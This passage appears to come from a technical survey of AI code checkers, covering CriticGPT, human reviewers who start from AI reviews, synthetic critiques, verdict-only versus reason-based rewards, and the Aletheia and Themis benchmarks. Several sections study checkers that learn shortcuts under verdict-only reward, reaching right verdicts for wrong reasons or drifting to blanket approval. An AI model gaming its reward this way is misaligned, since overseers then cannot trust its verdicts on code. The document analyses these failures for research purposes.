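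### The classifier in the appendix

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code, partly to confirm that the inserted bugs left no obvious traces. Half the test code had been altered, so guessing would be right half the time. Small classifiers struggled, and larger ones did steadily better. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

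This comparison is unfair to the classifier, which scores zero by construction because the cases were chosen for its failures. If two equally good checkers each found 54% of all bugs independently, the second would still find 54% of the bugs the first missed. A fair comparison would also need to include how many of the bugs that critics missed would be flagged by the classifier.

The two models also had different tasks. A critic succeeded if any of its comments mentioned the bug, and wrong comments did not count against it here. The classifier had to separate altered code from untouched code, so it could not do well by flagging everything. The untouched code came from ChatGPT and may have contained bugs of its own, and a classifier that detected them would have been marked wrong. The two kinds of checker were also trained on different examples, because the classifier's data included a large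 amount of other good and bad code from various sources.

The result shows that the two kinds of checker make different mistakes. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to extract all the information the model had about the code. Using both checkers on the same change may be worthwhile, although the experiment did not test how many false alarms the combination would produce.

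### When people had to choose the correct program

Neither of the main test sets included code known to be correct, so the study cannot give a false alarm rate in the usual sense, which is how often the critic would find fault with a correct program. It does report how often a critique of flawed code contained an invented bug. One experiment did use programs with known test results. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. Some of them also saw a critique of each solution.

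The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because correct solutions to such hard problems had taken many attempts to generate, while each solution received a single critique. They used an early critic without the search, so the finished version might have done better. Still, this experiment most directly measured whether critiques lead people to the right verdict on code. Its outcome is a reason for caution about the preference results, because a critique can look helpful to a rater who already has a description of the bug without helping someone who doesn't.

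The main experiments used simpler material. The altered answers were mostly Python and averaged about 400 tokens, with 95% no longer than 660. The critic could not look at other files, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that were spread across many lines or hard to locate. Their tests would not cover a pull request that breaks an assumption elsewhere in the codebase.

### Reviewers who start from an AI critique

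*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with a less favorable result. Twenty-nine developers completed 72 reviews of small Python and Java programs into which the researchers had inserted 48 problems. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that listed every inserted problem. The researchers had written this last kind themselves but told the developers it was generated automatically.

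| Starting point | Median share of inserted problems found | Distinct lines commented on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 371 |
| A review listing every problem | 100% | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of the inserted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. They mostly stayed on the lines the review pointed to. Their final reviews contained more low-severity complaints but no more of the serious problems. In one program, GPT-4 missed a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Starting from an AI review did not save time or make the developers more confident, even when the review was complete, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

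The experiment was small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a problem was almost exactly zero, but the published standard error implies a 95% range from about halving the odds to about doubling them. Most of the inserted problems were also maintainability issues, such as duplicated code, and only about 14 made the program behave incorrectly. The experiment is reasonable evidence that AI reviews change where people look, but weaker evidence that they don't affect how many bugs people find.

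These results fit better with CriticGPT's than they seem to. In both studies, people kept much of what the critic offered and added little, so an assisted reviewer finds roughly what the critic finds. CriticGPT's critiques helped human reviewers because it found more inserted bugs than they did, while reviews from GPT-4 with a generic prompt did not help because it found slightly fewer problems than unaided developers. The danger is that reviewers become less likely to look for bugs the critic misses. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers were often worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark study of AI reviewers, cites the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

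Several later field trials measured review time or developers' preferences. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a trial with more than 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant cut average review time by 23%. In randomised trials at Meta, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found that reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes, because they felt obliged to check the fixes as well as the original code. Hiding the fixes unless reviewers chose to open them removed the delay. At WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred an upfront AI review to asking for help as they went, though this depended on how well they knew the code. That preference may be a problem if an upfront review also narrows their search.

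McAleese and colleagues thought that a single critique might help people much less than a longer exchange, such as a debate in which two models argue for different answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives some support for this. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but the judges were choosing between answers to questions, which is quite different from reviewing code. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simpler forms of assistance in several subjects and found no overall advantage for the groups that received them.

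Tufano and colleagues suggest the simpler change of showing the AI review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. Reviewers would then search the whole program before seeing which parts the AI review discusses. This would give up any time saved by starting from the AI review, but in their experiment starting from it saved no time.

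## How explanations of errors are produced for training

For CriticGPT, contractors described the bugs they had inserted, and for GenRM, Gemini wrote rationales after being shown a reference solution. Other projects train the checker on a stronger model's reasoning, or reward correct verdicts without training the critique directly. With any of these methods, checking the explanation is much harder than comparing the verdict with a label, and a checker trained on bad explanations may learn to give the right verdict for the wrong reason.

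### Four recipes applied to the path check

Bug insertion starts from working code. A correct version of the path check compares the path with `BASE + os.sep`, so the prefix ends in a separator. A person or a model deletes `+ os.sep` and records that `../data-private/keys.txt` now passes the check. The checker trains on the altered function, with the record as its target critique. Automated versions usually confirm the bug with a test. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, SWE-smith, which alters code by fixed rules, has a model rewrite single functions, or has a model undo past pull requests. It keeps the changes that make a test fail.

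With a reference solution, a labelling model can explain a flaw that nobody planted. Suppose a model wrote the flawed path check, a test caught it, and the reference solution uses `commonpath`. By comparing the two versions, the labelling model can find that the flawed one compares characters while the reference compares folders, and work out which inputs the flawed check would wrongly accept. But two programs can differ in many harmless ways. The reference might also raise a different exception, and the labelling model could attribute the failure to that. In mathematics, a wrong intermediate number usually narrows the search for the error much more than a difference between two programs does.

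Copying a stronger model requires neither a planted bug nor a reference. The stronger model reads the function and writes out its reasoning and verdict, and a smaller model is trained to reproduce them. VulnLLM-R, a vulnerability checker covered in a later section, learned from teacher models this way. The student can inherit the teacher's blind spots, and it may copy the form of a critique better than its substance. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained small critics on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. An LLM judge rated 67% of the teacher's critiques as both correct and specific, but only 29% of the student's. Another 53% of the student's critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. For the path check, a vague critique might be "the path validation needs another look."

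Gandhi and colleagues then had the student write ten critiques at a time, asked a judge to pick the best and the worst, and trained the student to prefer the best to the worst. This raised the share of tasks solved by the six coding agents they tested by a further 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points. (A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps.) However, their critics advise an agent while it works and do not judge whether the finished code is correct. They also did not compare the critics with a classifier.

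A more capable model can produce worse training examples. Sonwane and colleagues trained models to repair bugs by imitating successful repairs by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 repaired more bugs, but the model trained on its repairs solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, while one trained on Claude's repairs in a similar setup solved 49.9%. They attribute the gap to how little written reasoning GPT-5's repairs contained.

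Verdict-only reward uses no example critiques. The checker writes several critiques of the path check, each ending in a verdict, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the right verdict more likely. If real findings lead to right verdicts more often than invented ones do, training on many programs should favour good critiques. For any single program, though, a critique that objects to missing files gets the same reward as one that identifies the neighbouring-folder flaw when both verdicts are right.

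### What survives a verdict filter

A filter like GenRM's, which discards rationales whose verdict disagrees with the label, still keeps those whose verdict was a correct guess. Suppose a labelling model reads 1,000 flawed programs, finds the error in 400 and guesses the verdict on the other 600. About half the guesses will be "incorrect", which matches the label, so the filter keeps about 700 rationales. About 300 of those, or 43%, don't identify the flaw.

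More generally, let p be the share of flaws that the labelling model finds, and g the chance that it answers "incorrect" when it has not found the flaw. Then:

unsound share of kept rationales = (1 − p)g / [p + (1 − p)g]

The unsound share of surviving rationales rises as flaws get harder to find. With p = 0.1 and g = 0.5, it is 82%. Retrying until a verdict matches also raises it. With four attempts at each program, about 560 of the 600 programs with guessed verdicts would eventually produce a rationale that passes, and the unsound share would rise from 43% to about 58%.

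A labelling model may not guess evenly. Subtle flaws look right, so a model that misses one may label the program "correct" nine times out of ten. With p = 0.4 and g = 0.1, the unsound share drops to 13%. But the filter then discards most of the programs whose flaws the model missed, so the training data consists mainly of flaws the model could already find. The checker would then learn little about the subtle flaws it is meant to catch.

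A reference solution helps by raising p. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied this to mathematics with a method called Mirror-Critique. A model with 7 billion parameters compared each solution with the reference and wrote a step-by-step critique, under instructions not to mention the reference. They kept the critiques whose verdict was right, and people then checked two samples of 30, judging 80% of one and 77% of the other to be accurate. About a fifth of the sampled critiques were therefore faulty, even though the model had seen the reference and reached the right verdict. With samples this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to two-fifths.

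A published example shows how an error can get past the filter. The problem is to find the fewest games 16 teams can play so that any three teams include two that have played each other. The critique rejects an answer of 65 and correctly calculates 120 − 64 = 56. But its first step applies the condition to the graph of games not played instead of the graph of games played. The filter does not remove the critique because the verdict and the corrected answer are both right.

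Yang and colleagues trained checkers to imitate these critiques, then trained them further with a reward based only on the verdict. At test time, a solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the checker wrote 16 critiques of each solution. Solutions that the checker approved in more of its critiques got more weight in a vote on the final answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved across five mathematics benchmarks.

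| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter solver | 7-billion-parameter solver |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Checker trained to imitate critiques | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| Same checker after verdict-only reward | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Skywork model that scores each step | 57.3 | 62.3 |

Training the checker to imitate synthetic critiques barely improved on plain voting. Most of the gain came from the reinforcement learning that followed. The imitation stage was probably still necessary, because the original model produced almost no usable critiques and often just repeated its instructions. The checker seems to have learned how to write a critique from the synthetic examples before learning to judge better through reinforcement learning.

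The Skywork model is the closest thing to a classifier in this comparison, and the critique-first checker beat it by less than one point at both sizes. The two were trained on different data, so the comparison is not matched. The checker's lead was larger when the system could decline to answer. Yang and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. On a scale where 100 means every answer is right, the smaller checker scored 32.7 and Skywork 17.6. For the larger solver, the scores were 31.3 and 27.4. Declining depends on a cut-off, so this test is closer to giving a verdict than best-of-N is, but none of these results involve code.

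### Filtering critiques without a reference

Many judgements have no reference solution. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, which filters critiques using human preferences instead. It starts with pairs of responses in which one is labelled as better. A model writes several critiques of each response and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each critique. Critic-RM keeps the pair only if the better response has the higher average score.

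This removes pairs that the model misjudges overall, but not individual bad critiques. Suppose the better response gets scores of 7, 8 and 6, and the worse one gets 5, 9 and 6. The averages are 7 and 6.7, so the pair stays in the data, including the critique that gave the worse response a 9. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second stage. In one version, the model rates its own critiques and keeps the highest-rated. In the other, it summarises several critiques into one, which favours points they share.

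Like averaging scores, both versions help with occasional mistakes but could easily make results worse when the flaw is subtle. If one critique in ten mentions the neighbouring folder, a summary of the most common points would probably leave it out. A model that doesn't understand why the folder matters might also give that critique a low rating.

Critic-RM trains the same model to write critiques and to give a score after reading them. Training concentrates on critiques first and on scoring in the final pass through the data, because critique writing benefits from repetition while scoring models overfit if they see the same examples many times. Yu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over score-only reward models, which represent the classifier approach, and over models prompted to act as judges. The training data covered some coding tasks, but the reported gain combines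 more than ten tasks from several fields, so it is weak evidence about code.

### When only the verdict earns a reward

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested verdict-only reward on code. They took about 23,000 programming problems, set some aside for critique training, and had a model write a solution to each of those. They then trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to critique the solutions. A critique earned a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the solution's label and 0 otherwise.

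Solutions labelled correct could still contain errors. Ruan and colleagues ran each solution on up to 30 tests and labelled it correct if it passed more than 80% of them. They set the threshold below 100% because some correct programs ran out of time on slow tests. They also removed tests longer than 200 tokens, which cut the average test input from about 96,000 characters to 40. With 30 tests, a program could fail five and still count as correct. If one of the 30 used a neighbouring folder, the path check would fail that test but pass the other 29 and be labelled correct. Training would then give the full reward to a fluent defence of the function and no reward to a critique that found the flaw.

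The method improved how the models write code, which was its aim. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8 across the coding benchmarks before training and 45.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning on test results. Replacing 20% of that training with critiques raised the average to 47.2. With 50% critiques it was 46.2, and with only critiques it fell to 44.5, slightly below its score before training. These results call for some caution because Ruan and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks, to choose which version of the model to keep.

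Ruan and colleagues also used the trained model as a checker, without a classifier. The 4-billion-parameter version wrote 10 solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem and 64 critiques of each solution, and they selected the solution with the most favourable verdicts. This did not improve the results, so although learning to critique had made the model better at writing code, it had not made it a useful checker of that code. They attribute the failure to models' known difficulty in evaluating their own finished answers. The loose labels may also have contributed, as may the fact that the model trained on another model's mistakes but then had to find its own.

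A reward for verdicts can also teach a checker to ignore the solution. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, Yang and colleagues found that their checker drifted towards calling everything incorrect. A balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions fixed this. In code review, most changes are probably sound, so a checker trained on unfiltered changes could learn to approve everything instead.

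Even with better labels, a model could still reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often this happens when models choose the better of two responses. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with reinforcement learning. This mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems, because the right number is hard to reach by luck. A verdict on code, like a choice between two responses, has only two possible values, so it can more easily be right by luck.

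Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, show that training can make the mismatch worse. They took expert comments on pairs of responses, including code, and split each comment into separate reasons. Another model then matched these one-to-one with the reasons that a judge gave, so a single broad complaint could not count several times. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave:

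rationale consistency = average of (total match score ÷ number of human reasons)

In one example, both o3 and o3-mini preferred the right advertisement, but o3 gave three of the four human reasons and o3-mini gave none. Even the best of 19 models averaged about 0.4. After training with a reward based only on the verdict, a judge's verdicts improved, but its consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Because the reward did not depend on careful checking, the judge learned easier ways to choose.

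### Rewarding the reasons as well

Both of these 2026 studies, by separate teams at Alibaba, add a reward for reasons that match human ones. In the January study, the method is called RM-NLHF. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1 plus a bonus λ if the critique is similar enough to a human critique. In the February study, RationaleRM multiplies the two parts:

reward = agreement with human reasons × whether the verdict is right

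With multiplication, a right verdict earns nothing if none of the reasons match.

Both methods use a form of reinforcement learning that compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. The table shows this calculation for eight invented critiques of the path check, with λ = 1 and perfect agreement for the critique that finds the flaw.

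| Critique | Number of critiques | Verdict-only | RM-NLHF | RationaleRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the neighbouring-folder flaw, says "incorrect" | 1 | +0.77 | +1.89 | +2.65 |
| Complains about something else, says "incorrect" | 4 | +0.77 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| Says "correct" | 3 | −1.29 | −1.13 | −0.38 |

Verdict-only reward encourages the four irrelevant complaints as strongly as the real finding. RM-NLHF still encourages them, but much less. RationaleRM discourages them as strongly as it discourages approving the function. That may be harsh if the complaints are valid, but it keeps the checker from being rewarded for a verdict that is correct only by luck.

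With RationaleRM's combined reward, consistency with human reasons rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the judge started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

RationaleRM's tests include code. Its judges had to pick the better of two responses, and the table gives the percentage they got right.

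| Judge and training reward | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 81.3 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 84.4 | 95.2 |

The percentages in the last column fit a set of only 42 pairs, so the 19-point gain there amounts to eight pairs. The gains of three to four points on RM-Bench are a more believable estimate. Wang and colleagues conclude that judges trained this way "genuinely verify code logic", which goes further than their test supports, because it only recorded which response the judge chose.

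The same comparison includes two Skywork models that return a score without a critique. They scored 54.5% and 56.6% on RM-Bench code and 50%, the same as guessing, on JudgeBench code. The generative checkers scored much higher on both. But the Skywork models are older and differ in base model and training data, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from writing critiques.

RM-NLHF includes a more practical test on code, in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions to each problem in HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, and a checker picked one. The model solved 77.1% of the problems with a single attempt. With eight attempts, a checker trained on verdicts alone picked a correct solution for 75.0%, slightly worse than having no checker. A checker also trained on reasons reached 86.0%. This is the best evidence here that rewarding reasons makes a code checker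 more useful, but it comes from one small benchmark of short functions, and the comparison was with another generative checker.

The gain was smaller across seven benchmarks of human preference, where removing the reward for reasons lowered RM-NLHF's average from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper prints an average of 64.8% for the full method, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%.) Small generative checkers also did worse than scoring models of similar size, such as an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer that averaged 68.7%. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-NLHF averaged 73.0%, slightly ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scorer at 71.8%.

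Human-written reasons are expensive, but models judged critiques poorly without them in a small test on 49 critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro told sound critiques from flawed ones 73% of the time unaided, and 92% of the time when it compared their main points with a human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. A model that filters synthetic rationales without a reference will probably miss many bad ones.

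RM-NLHF reduces the need for human critiques by training another model to predict the bonus for examples that don't have one. That model has to be updated as the checker changes, or its predictions get worse. Giving the bonus only on examples with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

Human reviewers also miss flaws. If a reviewer overlooked the neighbouring folder and complained only about missing files, both methods would reward the checker for repeating that complaint. RationaleRM gives a higher reward when matching reasons are nearer the top of the checker's list. If the reviewer gave one reason, the checker scores 1 for listing it first and 1/2 for listing it second, even if the first reason is a real flaw that the reviewer missed. Deliberately inserting bugs could avoid part of this problem, because the record of each change would supply the expected reason. Neither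 study used inserted bugs, and both relied on human comments about pairs of responses.

### Bugs that arise by accident

The record that comes with an inserted bug is useful only if the bug resembles those a checker will encounter. CriticGPT learned to omit from its critiques the kinds of error that were rare among its inserted bugs. BugPilot tested whether unintentional bugs make better training data than deliberately inserted ones.

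Sonwane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 work as a coding agent on 128 existing Python projects. In one condition, they told it to introduce a subtle bug. In the other, they told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and recorded a bug whenever an existing test failed. The accidental bugs involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate ones, and about ten times as much altered code. They were also harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of the accidental bugs and 55% of the deliberate ones.

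The repair agents started as 32-billion-parameter models that had already learned from about 5,600 successful repairs. Training on another 1,200 repairs of accidental bugs raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.9% to 51.9%, or about ten more tasks out of 500. The same number of repairs of deliberate bugs left it at 49.9%, and additional repairs from two existing collections brought it to 50.5% and 50.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, imitating repairs of accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, but reinforcement learning on those bugs raised it to 42.2%.

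The advantage of accidental bugs is small but worth taking seriously, and it may not come from their being unintended. They were also bigger and harder than the deliberate bugs. The deliberate bugs may also have been less useful because of their instructions, which suggested shared references, global state and objects modified in unexpected places. Most of the resulting bugs were of these kinds, and different instructions might have produced a more varied set.

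The result probably applies to checkers too, because a checker of AI-written code mostly reads changes by agents that were trying to add a feature or fix a problem, which is how BugPilot's accidental bugs arose. A checker trained on small planted changes may learn to look for a single odd line and miss a flaw caused by an inconsistency between two files.

But a repair agent starts with a description of the bug's symptoms, while a checker has to decide whether there is a flaw at all. BugPilot did not train any checkers. It also recorded a bug only when an existing test failed, so a team that runs its tests would catch all of these bugs without a checker. If an agent wrote the flawed path check in a project with no test for neighbouring folders, BugPilot would not count it as a bug.

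Accidental bugs are also harder to explain. The record of a deliberate bug can be one sentence about one line, whereas an accidental bug comes with a failing test and a change of more than 4,000 tokens, and somebody still has to find the cause. BugPilot had a model write a bug report from the test output, which is enough to start a repair but doesn't necessarily identify the faulty line. A later fix could serve as a reference solution, but a labelling model would then have to pick out the lines that fixed the bug, and a filter based on verdicts would not show whether it had picked the right ones.

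## Controlled tests on code whose correctness is known

A checker's verdict is much easier to grade than its critique. Researchers can run a program on a set of tests, record whether it passes them all, and see whether the checker agrees. In most experiments of this kind, checkers that reason at length do better than checkers that reason briefly. There is much less evidence about how critique-first checkers compare with classifiers. Testing the claim about subtle flaws would require training both from the same base model on the same data, and no published experiment seems to have done this for code.

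### Picking the one correct program

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (January 2026, later revised) ran the most careful of these experiments, *Aletheia*. They trained checkers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on competition programming problems. They had eight open models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java, ran each solution on about 25 tests, and built lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test. The checker reads the problem and the list, writes out its reasoning, and picks one program as correct. Lists of each length are equally common, so random guessing would be right about 32% of the time, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

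The checkers trained on 50,000 easy lists, in which the wrong programs passed at most half of their tests. In the hard test set, the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, so with 25 tests they failed three to seven. Pass rate is a usable measure of how subtle a flaw is, but it leaves out flaws like the one in the path check, which ordinary tests miss completely. Venkatkrishna and colleagues dropped problems whose tests let through more than a tenth of known-wrong submissions. The remaining tests could still let through up to a tenth, so some programs are probably mislabelled.

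In the main comparison, all the checkers learned from a verdict-only reward but differed in how they reasoned. Short reasoning is the ordinary step-by-step explanation that a chat model writes. Long-form reasoning, the style of newer reasoning models, includes trying ideas and backtracking when a problem appears. The table gives the percentage of hard lists on which each checker picked the right program, with the reasoning budget it had in training.

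| Reasoning and budget | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 4,096 tokens | 31.2 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Long-form, 4,096 tokens | 36.3 | 46.7 | 54.6 |
| Long-form, 8,192 tokens | 41.6 | 53.2 | 61.7 |
| Long-form, 16,384 tokens | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 |

These scores are the same in both versions of the paper. The revision adds the score expected from guessing, which shows that the smallest checker with short reasoning did no better than chance on hard lists. Longer reasoning helped the largest checker most, raising its score by almost 23 points from the first row to the last.

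The comparison between the first two rows is the least reliable because the checkers, though given the same budget, started from different models. The short-reasoning checkers started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and the long-form ones from versions of Qwen2.5 already trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Some of the 10-point gap at 14 billion parameters may come from that earlier training. The lower three rows share a starting model, so the rise from 54.6% to 66.8% is better evidence that a longer budget helps.

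The scores at the largest budget may understate the benefit. The 14-billion-parameter checker gave no readable verdict on almost 10% of the hard lists, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues counted those as wrong. When it gave a readable verdict, it was right about 74% of the time. Among lists with a readable verdict, the 7-billion-parameter checker's accuracy rose from about 54% to 59% with the last doubling of its budget, although its overall score showed no gain. The unreadable cases may have been harder than average, so these figures are probably slightly too high.

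These tests all use code, and the flaws in the hard set are reasonably subtle. But every checker in the table, including the weakest, writes before it answers. Aletheia therefore compares kinds and lengths of reasoning, and doesn't include a classifier that answers without writing first. A 14-billion-parameter classifier with the same training might have scored 40% or 65% on the hard set, and the strength of the claim about critiques depends on which.

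### What synthetic explanations contributed

Aletheia also compares training methods. In an appendix to the revised paper, Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested a method close to GenRM's. They sampled 100 pieces of reasoning from the starting models for each training list, kept those that picked the right program, and trained checkers to imitate them. Three other methods kept more of the full training recipe. The table gives the percentage of lists each checker got right.

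| What the checker learned from | Hard set, 7B | Hard set, 14B | All four test sets, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reasoning with the right verdict | 31.4 | 48.5 | 58.6 |
| Ready-made reasoning, right set against wrong | 51.2 | 67.6 | 73.9 |
| Its own fresh attempts, right ones only | 48.8 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Its own fresh attempts, right and wrong | 53.1 | 66.8 | 80.5 |

Training checkers to imitate explanations that reached the right verdict was the worst method at every size. The 7-billion-parameter checker trained this way did no better than chance on hard lists. Yang and colleagues likewise found that imitating synthetic critiques barely helped in mathematics.

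The result is not clear evidence against synthetic rationales, because better explanations might have taught the checkers more. The models that wrote these explanations did not see a reference solution, as Gemini did when it wrote GenRM's rationales. The only filter was whether the verdict was correct, and a guess would pass it about a third of the time.

The second row of the table is more encouraging. That checker was also trained on explanations that had led to the wrong program, and it learned to prefer the good ones. At 14 billion parameters, it matched the full method on hard lists, and a training run cost roughly $5,500 instead of $29,000 at the rental price the study assumed. It did less well elsewhere, and at 1.5 billion parameters it gave a readable verdict less than half the time. Still, the results suggest that synthetic explanations are useful for code when a checker learns from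 the bad ones as well as the good ones.

### Stronger authors and a practical test

A checker is most useful if it can judge code by a model stronger than itself. The best 14-billion-parameter checker's accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.0% on easy lists by the weaker code-writing models to 83.7% on easy lists by stronger models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. Near-miss errors were much harder for it, and its accuracy on the hard set was 66.8%. Aletheia has no test set of near-miss errors by strong models, though reviewers of current AI-written code face that case most often.

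The revision added a test closer to ordinary use. A 7-billion-parameter code model wrote 16 solutions to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and each of 21 checkers picked one solution per problem. Random choice would have solved 15.6% of the problems, and a perfect checker would have solved 26.2%. The checkers' picks solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best checker achieved almost 90% of the possible gain over random choice. Ruan and colleagues found no gain from using their checker to select solutions on the same benchmark, perhaps because it judged its own solutions and was trained on less strict labels.

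Venkatkrishna and colleagues gained little by running the same checker up to eight times and taking the most common answer. Accuracy hardly changed with short reasoning and rose slightly with long-form reasoning, for example from 80.0% to 83.0% for a 7-billion-parameter checker choosing between two programs. No number of repeats they tried made up for a smaller training budget. This would be expected if a model makes the same mistakes on every run, as the arithmetic of correlated errors suggested for GenRM.

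They also measured how well the checkers put whole lists in order, which matters when a checker supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. The measure is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

On hard lists, the 14-billion-parameter checker scored 0.17 with short reasoning and 0.31 with the longest reasoning budget. If there were no ties, it ordered about 58% and 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On easy lists, the better checker scored 0.60, or about 80% of pairs under the same assumption. A reward this noisy on nearly correct programs would often favor the worse of two attempts.

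### The missing comparison with a classifier

One-pass classifiers for code do exist, and some are very good. Their usual training method differs slightly from the one described for GenRM's baseline. The classifier scores two programs separately, and its loss depends on the gap between the scores:

loss = −log σ(score of the better program − score of the worse one), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

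*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) trains a checker that scores each candidate program in a single pass. It leaves out checkers that score every step because the extra passes would remove the speed advantage. The training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of a better and a worse program. The loss is about 0.13 if the better program scores 2 points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. A single program's score therefore has no fixed meaning, and a team that wanted to use such a checker for code review would have to find a suitable cut-off separately.

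*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) used the same loss, with some additions, to train classifiers of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The training data were more than 350,000 pairs of programs, many taken from changes developers made on GitHub. The programs in each pair differed in one of five respects, including correctness and security. The paper also introduced a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and tested around 50 existing models on it.

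The results look bad for checkers that write a critique before giving a verdict. The table compares three 8-billion-parameter models built on Qwen3. It shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the better program a higher score.

| Model | How it scores | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-8B | One pass | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | One pass | 87.3 | 75.0 |
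| R3 | Reasons, then writes a score | 52.9 | 29.4 |

But 29.4% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, more likely because of ties than because the checker misjudged the code. Paul and colleagues note that written scores are coarse, so a model will often give both programs the same score. Suppose a checker gives both programs 4 out of 5 in 60% of pairs and orders three-quarters of the rest correctly. If ties count as failures, its accuracy is 30%, although it preferred the worse program in only 10% of pairs. GenRM avoids this problem by using the probability of "Yes" as its score. The comparison therefore partly tests the use of written scores, and reasoning before scoring may not have caused the low accuracy.

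Training data is the bigger difficulty. The three models share a base but learned from different examples. Paul and colleagues trained one version of Themis-RM-8B only on pairs that differed in correctness, and it scored 75.6% on security, about the same as Skywork's model. The version trained on all the data scored 93.3%, almost 18 points higher, though only the data had changed. A gap of that size between a classifier and a critique-first checker could therefore come entirely from their training data.

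Themis also had an advantage on this benchmark. Paul and colleagues collected about 78% of the benchmark's security pairs from GitHub changes by the same process as their training data, though from different repositories and later dates. A classifier might partly learn what programs tend to look like after a security fix, such as having an extra check near the top. That would help it order the two versions in a pair without understanding the vulnerability. The path check already has such a check near the top, but that check is wrong.

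Paul and Gurevych worked on both Aletheia and Themis, and each paper includes scores on the other's material. Two of these results favor different checkers. On the Themis benchmark, Aletheia's 1.5-billion-parameter checker with the longest budget was right on 57.9% of pairs, while a Themis classifier of similar size was right on 83.0%. On Aletheia's set of programs with misleading comments, Aletheia's 14-billion-parameter checker chose correctly from 83.7% of its lists of up to five programs. The Themis classifier of that size was right on between 76% and 79% of pairs from the same set, depending on the language, even though choosing between two programs should be easier. Each paper's checkers did better on the test that more closely resembled their training data. Aletheia's checkers could also compare programs directly, while the Themis classifiers scored each one alone.

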